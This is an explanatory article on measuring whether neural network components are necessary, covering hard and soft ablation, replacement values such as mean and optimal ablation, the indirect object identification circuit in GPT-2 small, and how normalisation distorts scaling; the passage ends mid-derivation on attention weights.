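# Soft ablation and other measures of whether a neural network component is necessary

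## What it means to call a component necessary

Ablation tests which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. A researcher removes one part, runs the network again on the same inputs, and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. If much of it is lost, researchers call the part necessary. A hard knockout removes the part completely, while a soft ablation only weakens it, for example to half its usual strength. In activation patching, the researcher instead replaces the part's output with its output on a different input. These methods are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a network produces its outputs.

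These methods often give different answers about the same network component, partly because of how networks work and partly because "necessary" can mean different things.

### Components and the residual stream

Most of the studies concern transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. Along the way it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of it that the field now shares: each component reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,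 a survey of the field, write the outcome as a sum over the model's L layers:

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the vector that represents the input tokens, h_L is the stream after the last layer, and each bracket holds what one layer added.

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, whose outputs are summed. A head moves information between positions. It computes a "query" at the current position, compares it with a "key" at each position available to it, and converts the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds information from those positions to the stream, in proportion to their weights. Researchers say a head attends to a word when the word's position has a large weight.

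The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. Each number between the two matrix multiplications is a neuron.

An activation is any value the network computes on a particular input, such as a neuron's single number or a head's output vector. The weights stay the same across inputs. Researchers also intervene on directions, which are fixed patterns across many numbers, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The word "component" covers all of these.

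Normalisation layers rescale the stream before a component reads it. For a fixed input, as Barez and colleagues note, this amounts to multiplying by roughly one common factor, so most analyses leave it out of the equations. The factor still matters for ablation, because removing a large contribution from the stream changes it and so rescales everything that remains. A last matrix converts the final stream into one score per token, called the logit. If two logits differ by d, the token with the higher logit is e^d times as probable as the other. Many ablation studies measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

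The additive design also lets information bypass any component, because whatever earlier components wrote stays in the stream, where later components can read it directly. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) make this point about transformers in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The output after a removal therefore depends on both the component removed and the information the rest of the model carries.

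### Removal as an intervention

The formal idea behind removal comes from the theory of causal models. A causal model is a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from others. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, give the standard definition of an intervention, which is to replace the equation for a variable X with X = x and leave every other equation alone. A researcher does the same in a network by running it as far as the chosen head, replacing the value the head computed, and letting the remaining layers compute from there. Earlier components are unaffected, and later ones keep the same weights but receive different input.

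Ablating a component gives stronger evidence of its role than observing its activity, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a similar finding about human vision. An object's category can be decoded from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

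The effect of removal is then a subtraction:

effect = behaviour of the intact model − behaviour after the removal

A component's effect is the model's average score over a set of inputs minus its average score with the component removed. If a model's mean logit difference is 3.5 and falls to 2.5 without a particular head, that head's effect is 1.0. A negative effect means that the model did better without the component. Barez and colleagues define necessity as all-or-nothing, meaning that behaviour B disappears when S is removed. Measured effects vary in degree, however, so researchers have to decide how large a drop counts.

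### Indirect object identification

Many studies use a small task called indirect object identification (IOI), named in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and much of its appeal is that it is tiny by present standards. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, its logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, a gap that corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

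Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads, and four groups of them recur in the later literature. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.)

- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
- Backup name mover heads, eight of them, mostly do little in the intact model and take over the copying when the name movers are gone.
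- Negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names, but push the score of the attended name down.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from the subject.

The remaining heads mostly detect that "John" has occurred twice and pass this on to the S-inhibition heads.

Removal alone could not have produced these descriptions. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, because an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Wang and colleagues needed other evidence for the roles. To check that the name movers copy names, for instance, they worked out what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for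 an average head.

### What the claim has to name

A claim that a component is necessary can be checked only if it specifies what the component is necessary for. Head 10.7, for example, is a negative name mover that lowers the logit difference on IOI, so by that measure the model does better without its contribution. Wang and colleagues speculate, however, that such heads help the model hedge and so avoid very large prediction errors. If this is right, head 10.7 hinders performance on IOI but helps keep the model's average prediction error low.

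Even once the behaviour is settled, whether a component counts as necessary can depend on how performance is measured. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the other name in 99.3% of IOI sentences but gives it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task and model with its own prompts, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Removing a component could easily change one of these figures without changing another.

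A component found necessary on the original templates cannot be assumed to be necessary on other inputs. Wang and colleagues added a second mention of the indirect object, so that both names occurred twice. For instance, they placed a remark that Mary had a good day between the trip to the store and John's gift. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit 23% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand the model's mechanism on these sentences.

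Finally, a claim that a component is necessary should specify what replaces it, since something must take its place. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" tests where the model handles the landmark, while using activations from an Italian version of the prompt tests where it handles the language.

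According to *Criterion I1 — Necessity*, an online checklist for interpretability claims, a claim that a component is necessary should state the method of removal, the metric, the size of the change and the number of prompts. It should also rest on at least two methods of removal and at least 30 to 50 prompts. That seems a sensible minimum, although a component found necessary on one set of prompts could turn out not to be on another.

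Earlier work in neuroscience shows the risk of drawing conclusions from a single kind of removal. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a song region disrupted singing at once, while birds whose region was permanently destroyed recovered from the resulting deficit. The sudden silencing also disturbed downstream regions. The effect of removing a component always combines the loss of that component with the response of the parts around it.

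### Necessary and sufficient

A lamp wired in series with two switches lights only when both are closed. Opening either switch turns the lamp off, so each is necessary. If both are open, closing just one leaves the lamp off, so neither is sufficient.

The results reverse when the same switches are wired in parallel. If both are closed, opening one leaves the lamp on, so an experimenter who tests the switches one at a time will conclude that neither is necessary. Closing either switch lights the lamp if both start open.

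Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with AND gates and OR gates. Breaking components one at a time in a working model finds both inputs to an AND gate but misses both inputs to an OR gate. Restoring components one at a time in a failing model does the opposite. Real transformers contain approximations to both gates. The name movers rely on the S-inhibition heads, which is roughly an AND gate. The name movers and their backups are closer to an OR gate, except that the backups become active mostly when the name movers are knocked out. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that the model could still do the task after they knocked out all the name movers together.

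Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 and interpretability researchers mostly take for granted. In its simple version, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. When several similar causes act at once, none of them passes that test, so a method built on it will systematically miss them.

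The opposite mistake is also common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a typical case in which a researcher patches a set of components, sees the behaviour change, and reports having found *the* mechanism. The experiment shows only that this intervention is enough to shift the output on average. Patching other components might shift it just as well, and the behaviour might have survived without the patched ones.

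### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave necessity a numerical form in 1999. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, started from a legal standard, under which a plaintiff wins if the defendant's action was "more probable than not" the cause of the damage. Let X = 1 mean that the suspected cause was present and Y = 1 that the outcome occurred. In the notation of Galhotra and Halpern, where [X ← 0] means "if X were set to 0", the probability of necessity is

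PN = Pr( [X ← 0](Y = 0) | X = 1 and Y = 1 )

The probability of necessity is how often the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, among cases where the cause was present and the outcome followed. The probability of sufficiency is how often supplying the cause would have produced the outcome, among cases where both were absent.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in a follow-up also titled *Probabilities of Causation*, work through an invented lawsuit over whether a drug killed Mr. A, who chose to take it and died. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 of those who take the drug die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who do not. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it.

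Among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, half of them users, the trial's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 implies that 28 would have died if nobody had taken it. But 28 non-users died, which accounts for all of those deaths. The two users who died would therefore have survived without the drug, so it was necessary for their deaths, and PN is (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1. On the same figures, the probability of sufficiency is at most 0.031, so the drug would kill very few of the surviving non-users.

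Using the trial data alone, the usual shortcut gives a quite different answer: 1 − 1/RR = 0.125, where RR is the relative risk, here 16/14. Tian and Pearl show that this shortcut equals PN only if people who take the drug would have the same risk without it as people who don't take it, and the drug never prevents a death. The first condition does not hold in Mr. A's case.

Unlike a patient, a network can be run twice on the same input, with and without the component, so a researcher can observe the counterfactual and calculate the probability of necessity (PN) by counting. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and removing a head makes 180 of those 900 answers wrong, the head's PN is 180/900, or 0.2. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies a closely related measure to models that handle images and text. It tests each example separately and reports the share that pass, which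 it calls the "necessity rate".

The assumption that a cause never prevents the outcome needs particular care in networks, as the negative name movers show. If the same removal also turned 30 wrong answers into right ones, the number of right answers would fall by only 150 in 1,000, and this net figure would understate the damage. PN also counts only answers that flip. A removal that halved the logit difference, which is the model's margin for the right name, on every IOI sentence would score zero because it would change no answers.

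## Hard knockout and the choice of replacement value

A hard knockout replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The choice of value can greatly affect how much damage the knockout does. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) tested GPT-2 small on the IOI task and found that, for the median attention head or MLP block, setting the output to zero did about nine times as much damage as setting it to a carefully chosen constant.

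### The replacement values

A(x) is the component's activation on input x, and M(x, a) is the model's output on x when the value a replaces A(x). X′ is an input drawn at random from a reference set, and E denotes an average.

| Method | Replacement value a | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | What if the component added nothing? |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X′)] | What if it made its average contribution on every input? |
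| Resample ablation | A(X′) | What if its output came from a different input? |
| Counterfactual ablation | A(π(x)), where π(x) is x without the detail the task turns on | What if it lacked only that detail? |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + Z, with Z drawn from a normal distribution around zero | How exact does its value have to be? |
| Peak ablation | the most frequent value of A(X′) | What if it stayed at its usual value? |
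| Optimal ablation | the a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))], where L is a loss | How well could the rest of the model do without its information? |

Gaussian noise and counterfactual ablation are less complete than a hard knockout because the replacement value still depends on x. Adding noise to A(x) leaves A(x) in the sum, and a counterfactual prompt shares most of its words with the original. Li and Janson therefore class both methods as partial.

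In an architecture where every component adds to a shared stream, zeroing a head removes everything it adds. A head may add roughly the same vector on every input, and later layers may rely on that fixed offset. Mean ablation keeps the offset and removes only the information that varies with the input.

The reference set determines what else the mean keeps. An average over IOI sentences preserves whatever all those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. Li and Janson average separately at each token position, but IOI prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation. To avoid this, they pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

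Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) introduced peak ablation in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin as the replacement value. They hypothesize that a neuron has a resting value, usually near zero, and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. Some neurons they plotted have two peaks, neither at zero. The mean of such a neuron's activations can fall between the peaks, at a value the neuron rarely takes.

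### Freezing attention patterns

Removing a head changes both the information later heads can move and the positions they attend to. Pattern-preserving ablation measures the damage while holding attention fixed. The researcher runs the intact model and stores every attention pattern, then removes the head and runs the model again, forcing the remaining heads to use the stored patterns. Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns in this way to work out how much heads contribute through chains of other heads.

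Pattern-preserving ablation would miss most of the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention. With frozen patterns, the name movers would keep attending to "Mary" whether or not the S-inhibition heads were present. A head that scores high under ordinary ablation and low under pattern-preserving ablation probably acts by steering attention.

### Lost information and false information

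A replacement can do damage in two ways. The model loses information about x that it would have used, which Li and Janson call deletion. The new value may also carry false information, which they call spoofing.

For example, resampling a name mover head might replace its output on a sentence about Mary and John with its output on a sentence about Anna and Tom, which would raise the score of "Anna". The measured damage would then include both the lost evidence for "Mary" and the added evidence for "Anna".

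Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, two labels, and one component that carries all the information about which input is present. Without that information, the sensible output is 50% for each label. The loss, measured as KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another), is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

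Spoofing can also introduce a value that conflicts with the information in the untouched components, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. Pochinkov and colleagues similarly distinguish lost information from added "noise". They expect the lost information to reduce performance by the same amount whichever constant replaces the neuron's activation, while the noise should grow with the constant's distance from the neuron's resting value. If they are right, any difference in performance between two constants at the same neuron comes from the noise alone.

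### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask what the best performance is that the model could have achieved on a task without this component. They score each method by its loss gap Δ, the average KL divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's. Any departure from the intact model's predictions counts as damage on this measure, so removing the negative name mover 10.7 would too, even though it raises the logit difference.

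They then show that no hard knockout can have a smaller gap than the best constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the component on every input:

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Zero and mean ablation each set a to one fixed value. Resampling draws a at random, independently of the current input, so its loss is an average of g over many values. None of these losses can be lower than the minimum of g, so Δ_opt ≤ Δ for all three methods. None of the replacement values, including the best constant, carries information about the current input, so Li and Janson attribute the whole excess, Δ − Δ_opt, to spoofing.

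If the rest of the network were linear in the component's activation and the loss were squared error, the best constant would be the mean. Real networks are far from linear, so Li and Janson start at the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. They compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small:

| Method | Average Δ | Δ_opt as a share of Δ, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
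|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

They treat counterfactual ablation as the best earlier estimate of the effect of deleting a component, because a matched prompt introduces few contradictions. Optimal ablation comes closest to counterfactual ablation's ranking of components and doesn't need matched prompts, which are hard to construct for many tasks.

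Li and Janson also compared the methods in a search for IOI circuits, keeping some of the connections between components and ablating the rest. With 1,000 connections kept, optimal ablation's fitted constants gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. Optimal ablation also narrowed the gap between the circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand and the best circuit of the same size, whose loss was only 29% lower. Under the other methods, automatic search found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built circuit's. Li and Janson reason that the hand-built circuit probably contains the important components, and that spoofing by everything outside it had inflated its loss.

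Li and Janson also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The established procedure, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject's tokens and then restores one part of the network at a time to measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Noise cut that probability from an average of 30.6% to 12.3%, while using a fitted constant instead cut it to 8.7%, which suggests that noise left part of the subject's identity in place. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise. In the middle layers, around 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson chose each constant to make recovery as large as possible, which may account for some of the higher recovery in layers 30 to 34 but cannot explain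 the lower recovery in the middle layers.

### What a fitted constant can hide

The inequality guarantees that optimal ablation gives the smallest gap, but that gap may not measure deletion alone. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, since every available value may convey something to later layers. The gap can also understate the effect of deletion, because a fitted constant can supply part of what the component used to provide.

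Suppose a head writes the same vector on every IOI sentence, and this vector raises the score of names in general. The best constant is that vector, so Δ_opt is zero and the head looks irrelevant. Mean ablation over IOI sentences gives the same result, because the mean is also that vector. Zero ablation, however, might stop the model from producing names at all. The head is therefore unnecessary for choosing between "Mary" and "John" but may be necessary for producing a name.

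A constant replacement value might also activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task. Li and Janson concede this, but think it unlikely in complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Their own test case weakens this argument, because the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are such spare mechanisms.

The averages in the table also give some reason for caution. For half of the components, the optimal gap is at least 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, yet the average optimal gap over all components is only about an eighth of the average counterfactual gap. This is possible only if fitted constants repair most of the damage at the components where counterfactual ablation does most of its harm. Perhaps nearly all of that damage was spoofing, which is plausible when the counterfactual prompt contains other names. But these components are also the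 most likely to matter for the task, and we cannot tell from the figures whether the constant removed spoofing or concealed a dependence.

A large optimal gap is therefore better evidence than a small one. If the behaviour fails under the best constant, it fails under every constant, so the component's variation across inputs must matter. This conclusion depends on a good search, because gradient descent may miss the best constant. If the behaviour survives, the component may be unnecessary, or the constant may be an adequate substitute for it.

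Training with dropout can also reduce spoofing. Dropout sets random activations to zero, so the network learns to treat zero as a sign that information is missing. Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages redundancy, with many components performing the same computation. Zero ablation would then be a cleaner measure, but the network would be harder to separate into parts with distinct functions.

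### How much the choice changes results

In an early comparison, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing a unit at its mean hurt the performance of image-recognition networks more than fixing it at zero (*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*). They used zero from then on. Zero probably did less harm because these units output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers constantly received zeros during training. A unit fixed at its mean instead sends a weak signal on every image.

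Pochinkov and colleagues removed random neurons from attention heads in four transformers and found that no replacement method was consistently best. The language model Mistral 7B predicts the next token correctly 60.1% of the time when intact. With half of these neurons removed, its accuracy was 51.3% under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation. Resampling reduced accuracy to between 18% and 27%, but the substitute inputs were random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which is a harsher test than swapping one IOI sentence for another. In an image transformer, peak, mean and zero ablation did not differ significantly. In RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, peak ablation did slightly better with half the neurons removed, but with 90% removed, accuracy was 6.4% under peak ablation and 11.2% under zero ablation.

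More recent work on language models finds that zero and mean ablation often agree. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed groups of components that automatic methods had identified as important, across six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. Their mean ablation replaced each activation with its average at the same position over altered prompts that called for different answers. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 for groups of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.98 for groups of individual neurons. The necessity scores hardly differed on average, although for one kind of neuron group in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct the score was 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation.

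*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) helps explain when zero and mean ablation agree. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, the researchers found the 1% of units (individual numbers in the residual stream) that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then removed those units and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Across phenomena, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of seven models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Mean activations were around 0.0001 or less in those five models, but often well away from zero in GPT-2 XL.

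In those five models, then, the two methods were nearly the same intervention, so their agreement is weak evidence that the result is robust. This is more of a concern because the mean, as described, appears to be a single average over all units in all layers. Positive and negative values would largely cancel in that average even if individual units had means far from zero.

The same experiment shows why a control matters as much as a correlation. Removing the selected units lowered accuracy by similar amounts under zero ablation (7.61 percentage points) and mean ablation (7.88 points). Removing random units lowered it by 1.68 points under zero ablation but 5.82 under mean ablation. The evidence that the selected units matter is the difference between these two effects, which was 5.9 points under zero ablation and 2.1 under mean ablation.

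In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for weights. They replaced weights in a small Gemma model with zero, with the mean of the whole matrix, or with the mean of the weight's row or column, and compared how far each replacement shifted the model's predictions. The shifts from zeroing had a correlation of 0.85 with those from the matrix mean, 0.79 with those from row means and 0.68 with those from column means. The correlation fell as the replacement values grew from 0.2% to 4.9% of the size of the removed weights.

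### Activations the network never produces

All these methods can put a network into a state that no real input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a geometric argument to show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Take the first neuron's value from the point at the disc's right-hand edge and the second neuron's value from the point at its top edge. The combined point lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, although each value is ordinary on its own. Combining values from different points can produce a point outside nearly any shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

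In the disc example, if all of a neuron's natural values lie on one side of zero, setting it to zero always moves the point out of the disc, while setting it to its mean, the value at the centre, keeps the point inside. The mean loses this advantage when the natural activations form a ring, because the centre is then empty.

Grant and colleagues measured the problem in three interventions that edit activations, but did not test zero or mean ablation. In all three, the edited activations lay further from the natural ones than natural activations lay from each other. Grant and colleagues do not treat every such departure as harmful. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, a change v with Wv = 0 leaves the layer's output the same, because W(h + v) = Wh. A departure is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, because the network may then give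 the expected answer by a mechanism it does not normally use.

Li and Janson also consider "unnatural" too crude a criterion. A neuron's value can usually be predicted from the others in its layer, so almost any intervention creates a combination of values the network has never processed. Natural values can also mislead. Resampling a name mover head inserts an activation that the head produces on another input, but this activation still promotes the wrong name.

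Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations reveals the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four language models, so that they could tell which interventions relied on those pathways. They scored each warning sign by how often it ranked an intervention that succeeded through a planted pathway above one that did not, where 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that interventions that worked through the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others.

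A check further downstream did better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping later neurons within the range they have on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

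In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. But in Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen trained an intervention to change the model's choice of verb form while barring it from the direction that normally carries this information, and about 30% of its successes relied on out-of-range activity.

These experiments patched activations to change an answer. In a knockout, the corresponding error would be to judge a necessary component dispensable because the behaviour survives through a route the intact model does not use. Optimal ablation is probably the most prone to this error, because it selects the constant under which the behaviour survives best. When interventions were trained on models with out-of-range planted pathways, 81% to 100% of their successes on the he-or-she task came mainly through those pathways. The rate should be lower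 for optimal ablation, because training a single constant shared by all inputs allows much less freedom. Researchers could check by holding later neurons to their natural ranges after the knockout. If the behaviour then fails, its survival depended on abnormal activity.

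## Soft ablation by a scale factor

Soft ablation moves a component's activation, a, only part of the way to its replacement value, b. The researcher substitutes

a_s = b + s(a − b)

where s is the fraction kept. At s = 1 the model is intact, and at s = 0 the intervention is a hard knockout. If b is zero, the formula reduces to s × a, so s = 0.5 halves the output. If b is the mean, s = 0.5 halves the activation's distance from the mean.

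Researchers usually apply the factor with a gate. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), the gate is a number, either 0 or 1, that multiplies a head's output before it enters the residual stream. Soft ablation also allows values between 0 and 1. Later layers then receive the weakened output, which can change what they compute. Scaling only the head's direct contribution to the logits is different, because later layers still receive the head's full output.

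The name "soft ablation" is not settled. The studies described here use other terms, including scaling, partial removal, partial suppression, dose response and lesion severity, and some of these terms refer to different interventions:

| Intervention | What changes | At full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling an output | The activation moves towards b | The component passes on only b |
| Scaling an attention weight | A head attends less to one position and more to the others | The head ignores that position |
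| Damaging a fraction of the weights | Randomly chosen weights become zero | The whole weight matrix is zero |
| Adding graded noise | Random errors of growing size enter the weights or activations | Large errors, but no removal |

A weaker intervention does not always produce a more natural activation. All values of a_s lie on the straight line between a and b. For example, if natural activations form a ring and b is their mean, partial removal can produce an activation in the empty middle of the ring, as full removal does.

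### What a strength curve contains

A strength curve shows a behaviour Y, such as the logit difference, at each value of s. On a single input, the chain rule gives its slope:

Y′(s) = ∇Y(a_s) · (a − b)

The gradient ∇Y(a_s) lists how fast Y changes with each number in the activation. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. At s = 1 the slope is ∇Y(a) · (a − b), which a researcher can compute without removing anything. Gradient methods use this quantity to rank many components with little compute.

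The knockout effect is the total change along the curve:

Y(1) − Y(0) = ∫₀¹ Y′(s) ds

Because s covers an interval of length 1, this integral is also the average slope. The slope at s = 1 therefore predicts the knockout effect exactly if the curve is straight, but it can be too high or too low if the curve bends. Three invented curves, each with Y = 1 in the intact model, show how much the measures can differ.

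| Curve | Loss at half strength | Loss after knockout | Slope at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = s | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = min(1, 2s) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = 1 − 2s(1 − s) | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

In the first curve, every part of the output matters equally, and all three measures agree. In the second, the component supplies twice the signal that later layers need, so halving its output has no effect, but removing it destroys the behaviour.

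The third curve can be rewritten as s² + (1 − s)². The first term could be a main route with two steps, each scaled by s. The second could be a backup route that strengthens as the main one weakens. At half strength (s = 0.5), each route supplies a quarter of the original behaviour, so half of it is lost. After a knockout (s = 0), the backup supplies all of it, so the component looks unnecessary.

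Most published curves are averages over many inputs, so a straight curve does not prove that the behaviour fades gradually on any one input. Suppose each prompt fails abruptly once s drops below its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of correct answers then equals s, which gives a straight curve even though no single answer gets worse gradually. Plotting individual prompts would show whether each one fails gradually or abruptly.

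Partial and full removal agree in some networks. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) gives each component of a network a score that predicts how the output changes when the component is ablated. In ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, scores learned by halving activations also predicted the effects of setting them to zero. This would happen if the output changed roughly linearly with the scale factor. But the study used correlation to evaluate the predictions, so the result does not show that removal did twice as much damage as halving.

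### Partial removal of the name movers

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a strength curve on the IOI task for heads whose role is well understood. They scaled the outputs of GPT-2 small's three name mover heads together toward zero and tracked the eight backup name movers. The table gives the size of the backups' output relative to its size in the intact model, and the further loss in logit difference from ablating a backup after the name movers have been weakened.

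| Name movers removed | Logit difference | Loss | Size of backups' output | Further loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 0.081 | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.142 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 0.185 | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 0.226 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Removing the first quarter caused a loss of 0.081, while removing the last quarter caused a loss of only 0.041. Multiplying the first loss by four gives 0.324, which overstates the full loss of 0.226 by 43%. The exact figures are uncertain, since complete removal caused a loss of 0.284 in the same study's main experiment, but 0.324 is too high by that measure as well.

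These results suggest that even a mild intervention triggers the backups, which hide much of what the name movers contribute. In the intact model, the three heads directly add about 2.52 to the logit difference, according to Gong and colleagues. Removing a quarter of that should lower the logit difference by about 0.63 if nothing else changed, but the measured drop was 0.081. Other parts of the network therefore offset about 87% of the missing contribution, compared with about 91% after complete removal.

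The backups' output grew by nearly the same amount at each step, while the output of randomly chosen heads rose by only 0.6% in total. This steady growth does not by itself explain why removing each further quarter did less damage than removing the one before. The backups may have come to favour the right name more strongly per unit of output, since the size of an output does not determine how much it favours that name. Normalisation may also have contributed.

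Gong and colleagues point out that shrinking a component's output linearly need not change the logits linearly, because the remaining layers are nonlinear. Removing a fraction of a component therefore need not produce the same fraction of the knockout's effect on the logits.

### How normalisation can cancel a scaling

Scaling down a component whose output makes up much of the residual stream also reduces the stream's norm. The next normalisation layer then scales up everything in the stream, including what is left of that output.

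*Centered Ablation* (2026) derives the exact effect for a direction that a researcher weakens just before the final normalisation. Let κ be the cosine of the angle between the stream and that direction, so that κ² is the direction's share of the stream's squared length. With s as the fraction kept, the stream's length is multiplied by

√(1 − (1 − s²)κ²)

Normalisation then multiplies all the logits by the inverse of this factor, which is at least 1. Because the multiplier is positive, the logits stay in the same order, so this rescaling changes the logit difference but not a measure based on the model's top choice.

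In the extreme case, the whole stream lies along the direction, and κ = 1. Halving the component along that direction halves the entire stream, and normalisation restores it exactly. The strength curve is therefore flat for all s above zero, and the behaviour collapses only at s = 0.

Less extreme cases can be just as misleading. Suppose κ = 0.8 and the logit difference is 2.0, with half coming from the direction and half from the rest of the stream. Halving the direction reduces the sum of the contributions to 1.5, but it also shrinks the stream to 72% of its original length, so normalisation raises the logit difference to 2.08. Removing the direction completely leaves a contribution of 1.0, which normalisation raises to 1.67. So halving the direction appears to help slightly, even though removing it does harm. But when κ = 0.1, normalisation changes the result of halving by less than half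 a percent.

Researchers can separate this effect from the loss of the component's signal by freezing the normalisation. Gong and colleagues recorded the normalisation statistics of the intact run and reused them in runs with heads removed. As a check, they reused them in a run with nothing removed and recovered the original logits to within 0.001. They removed heads completely, but the method would work equally well at each point of a strength curve.

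Attention weights undergo a similar correction because they must sum to one. Suppose a head gives a position the weight w, and a researcher multiplies that weight by η before the weights are rescaled. The new weight is

w′ = ηw / (1 − w + ηw)

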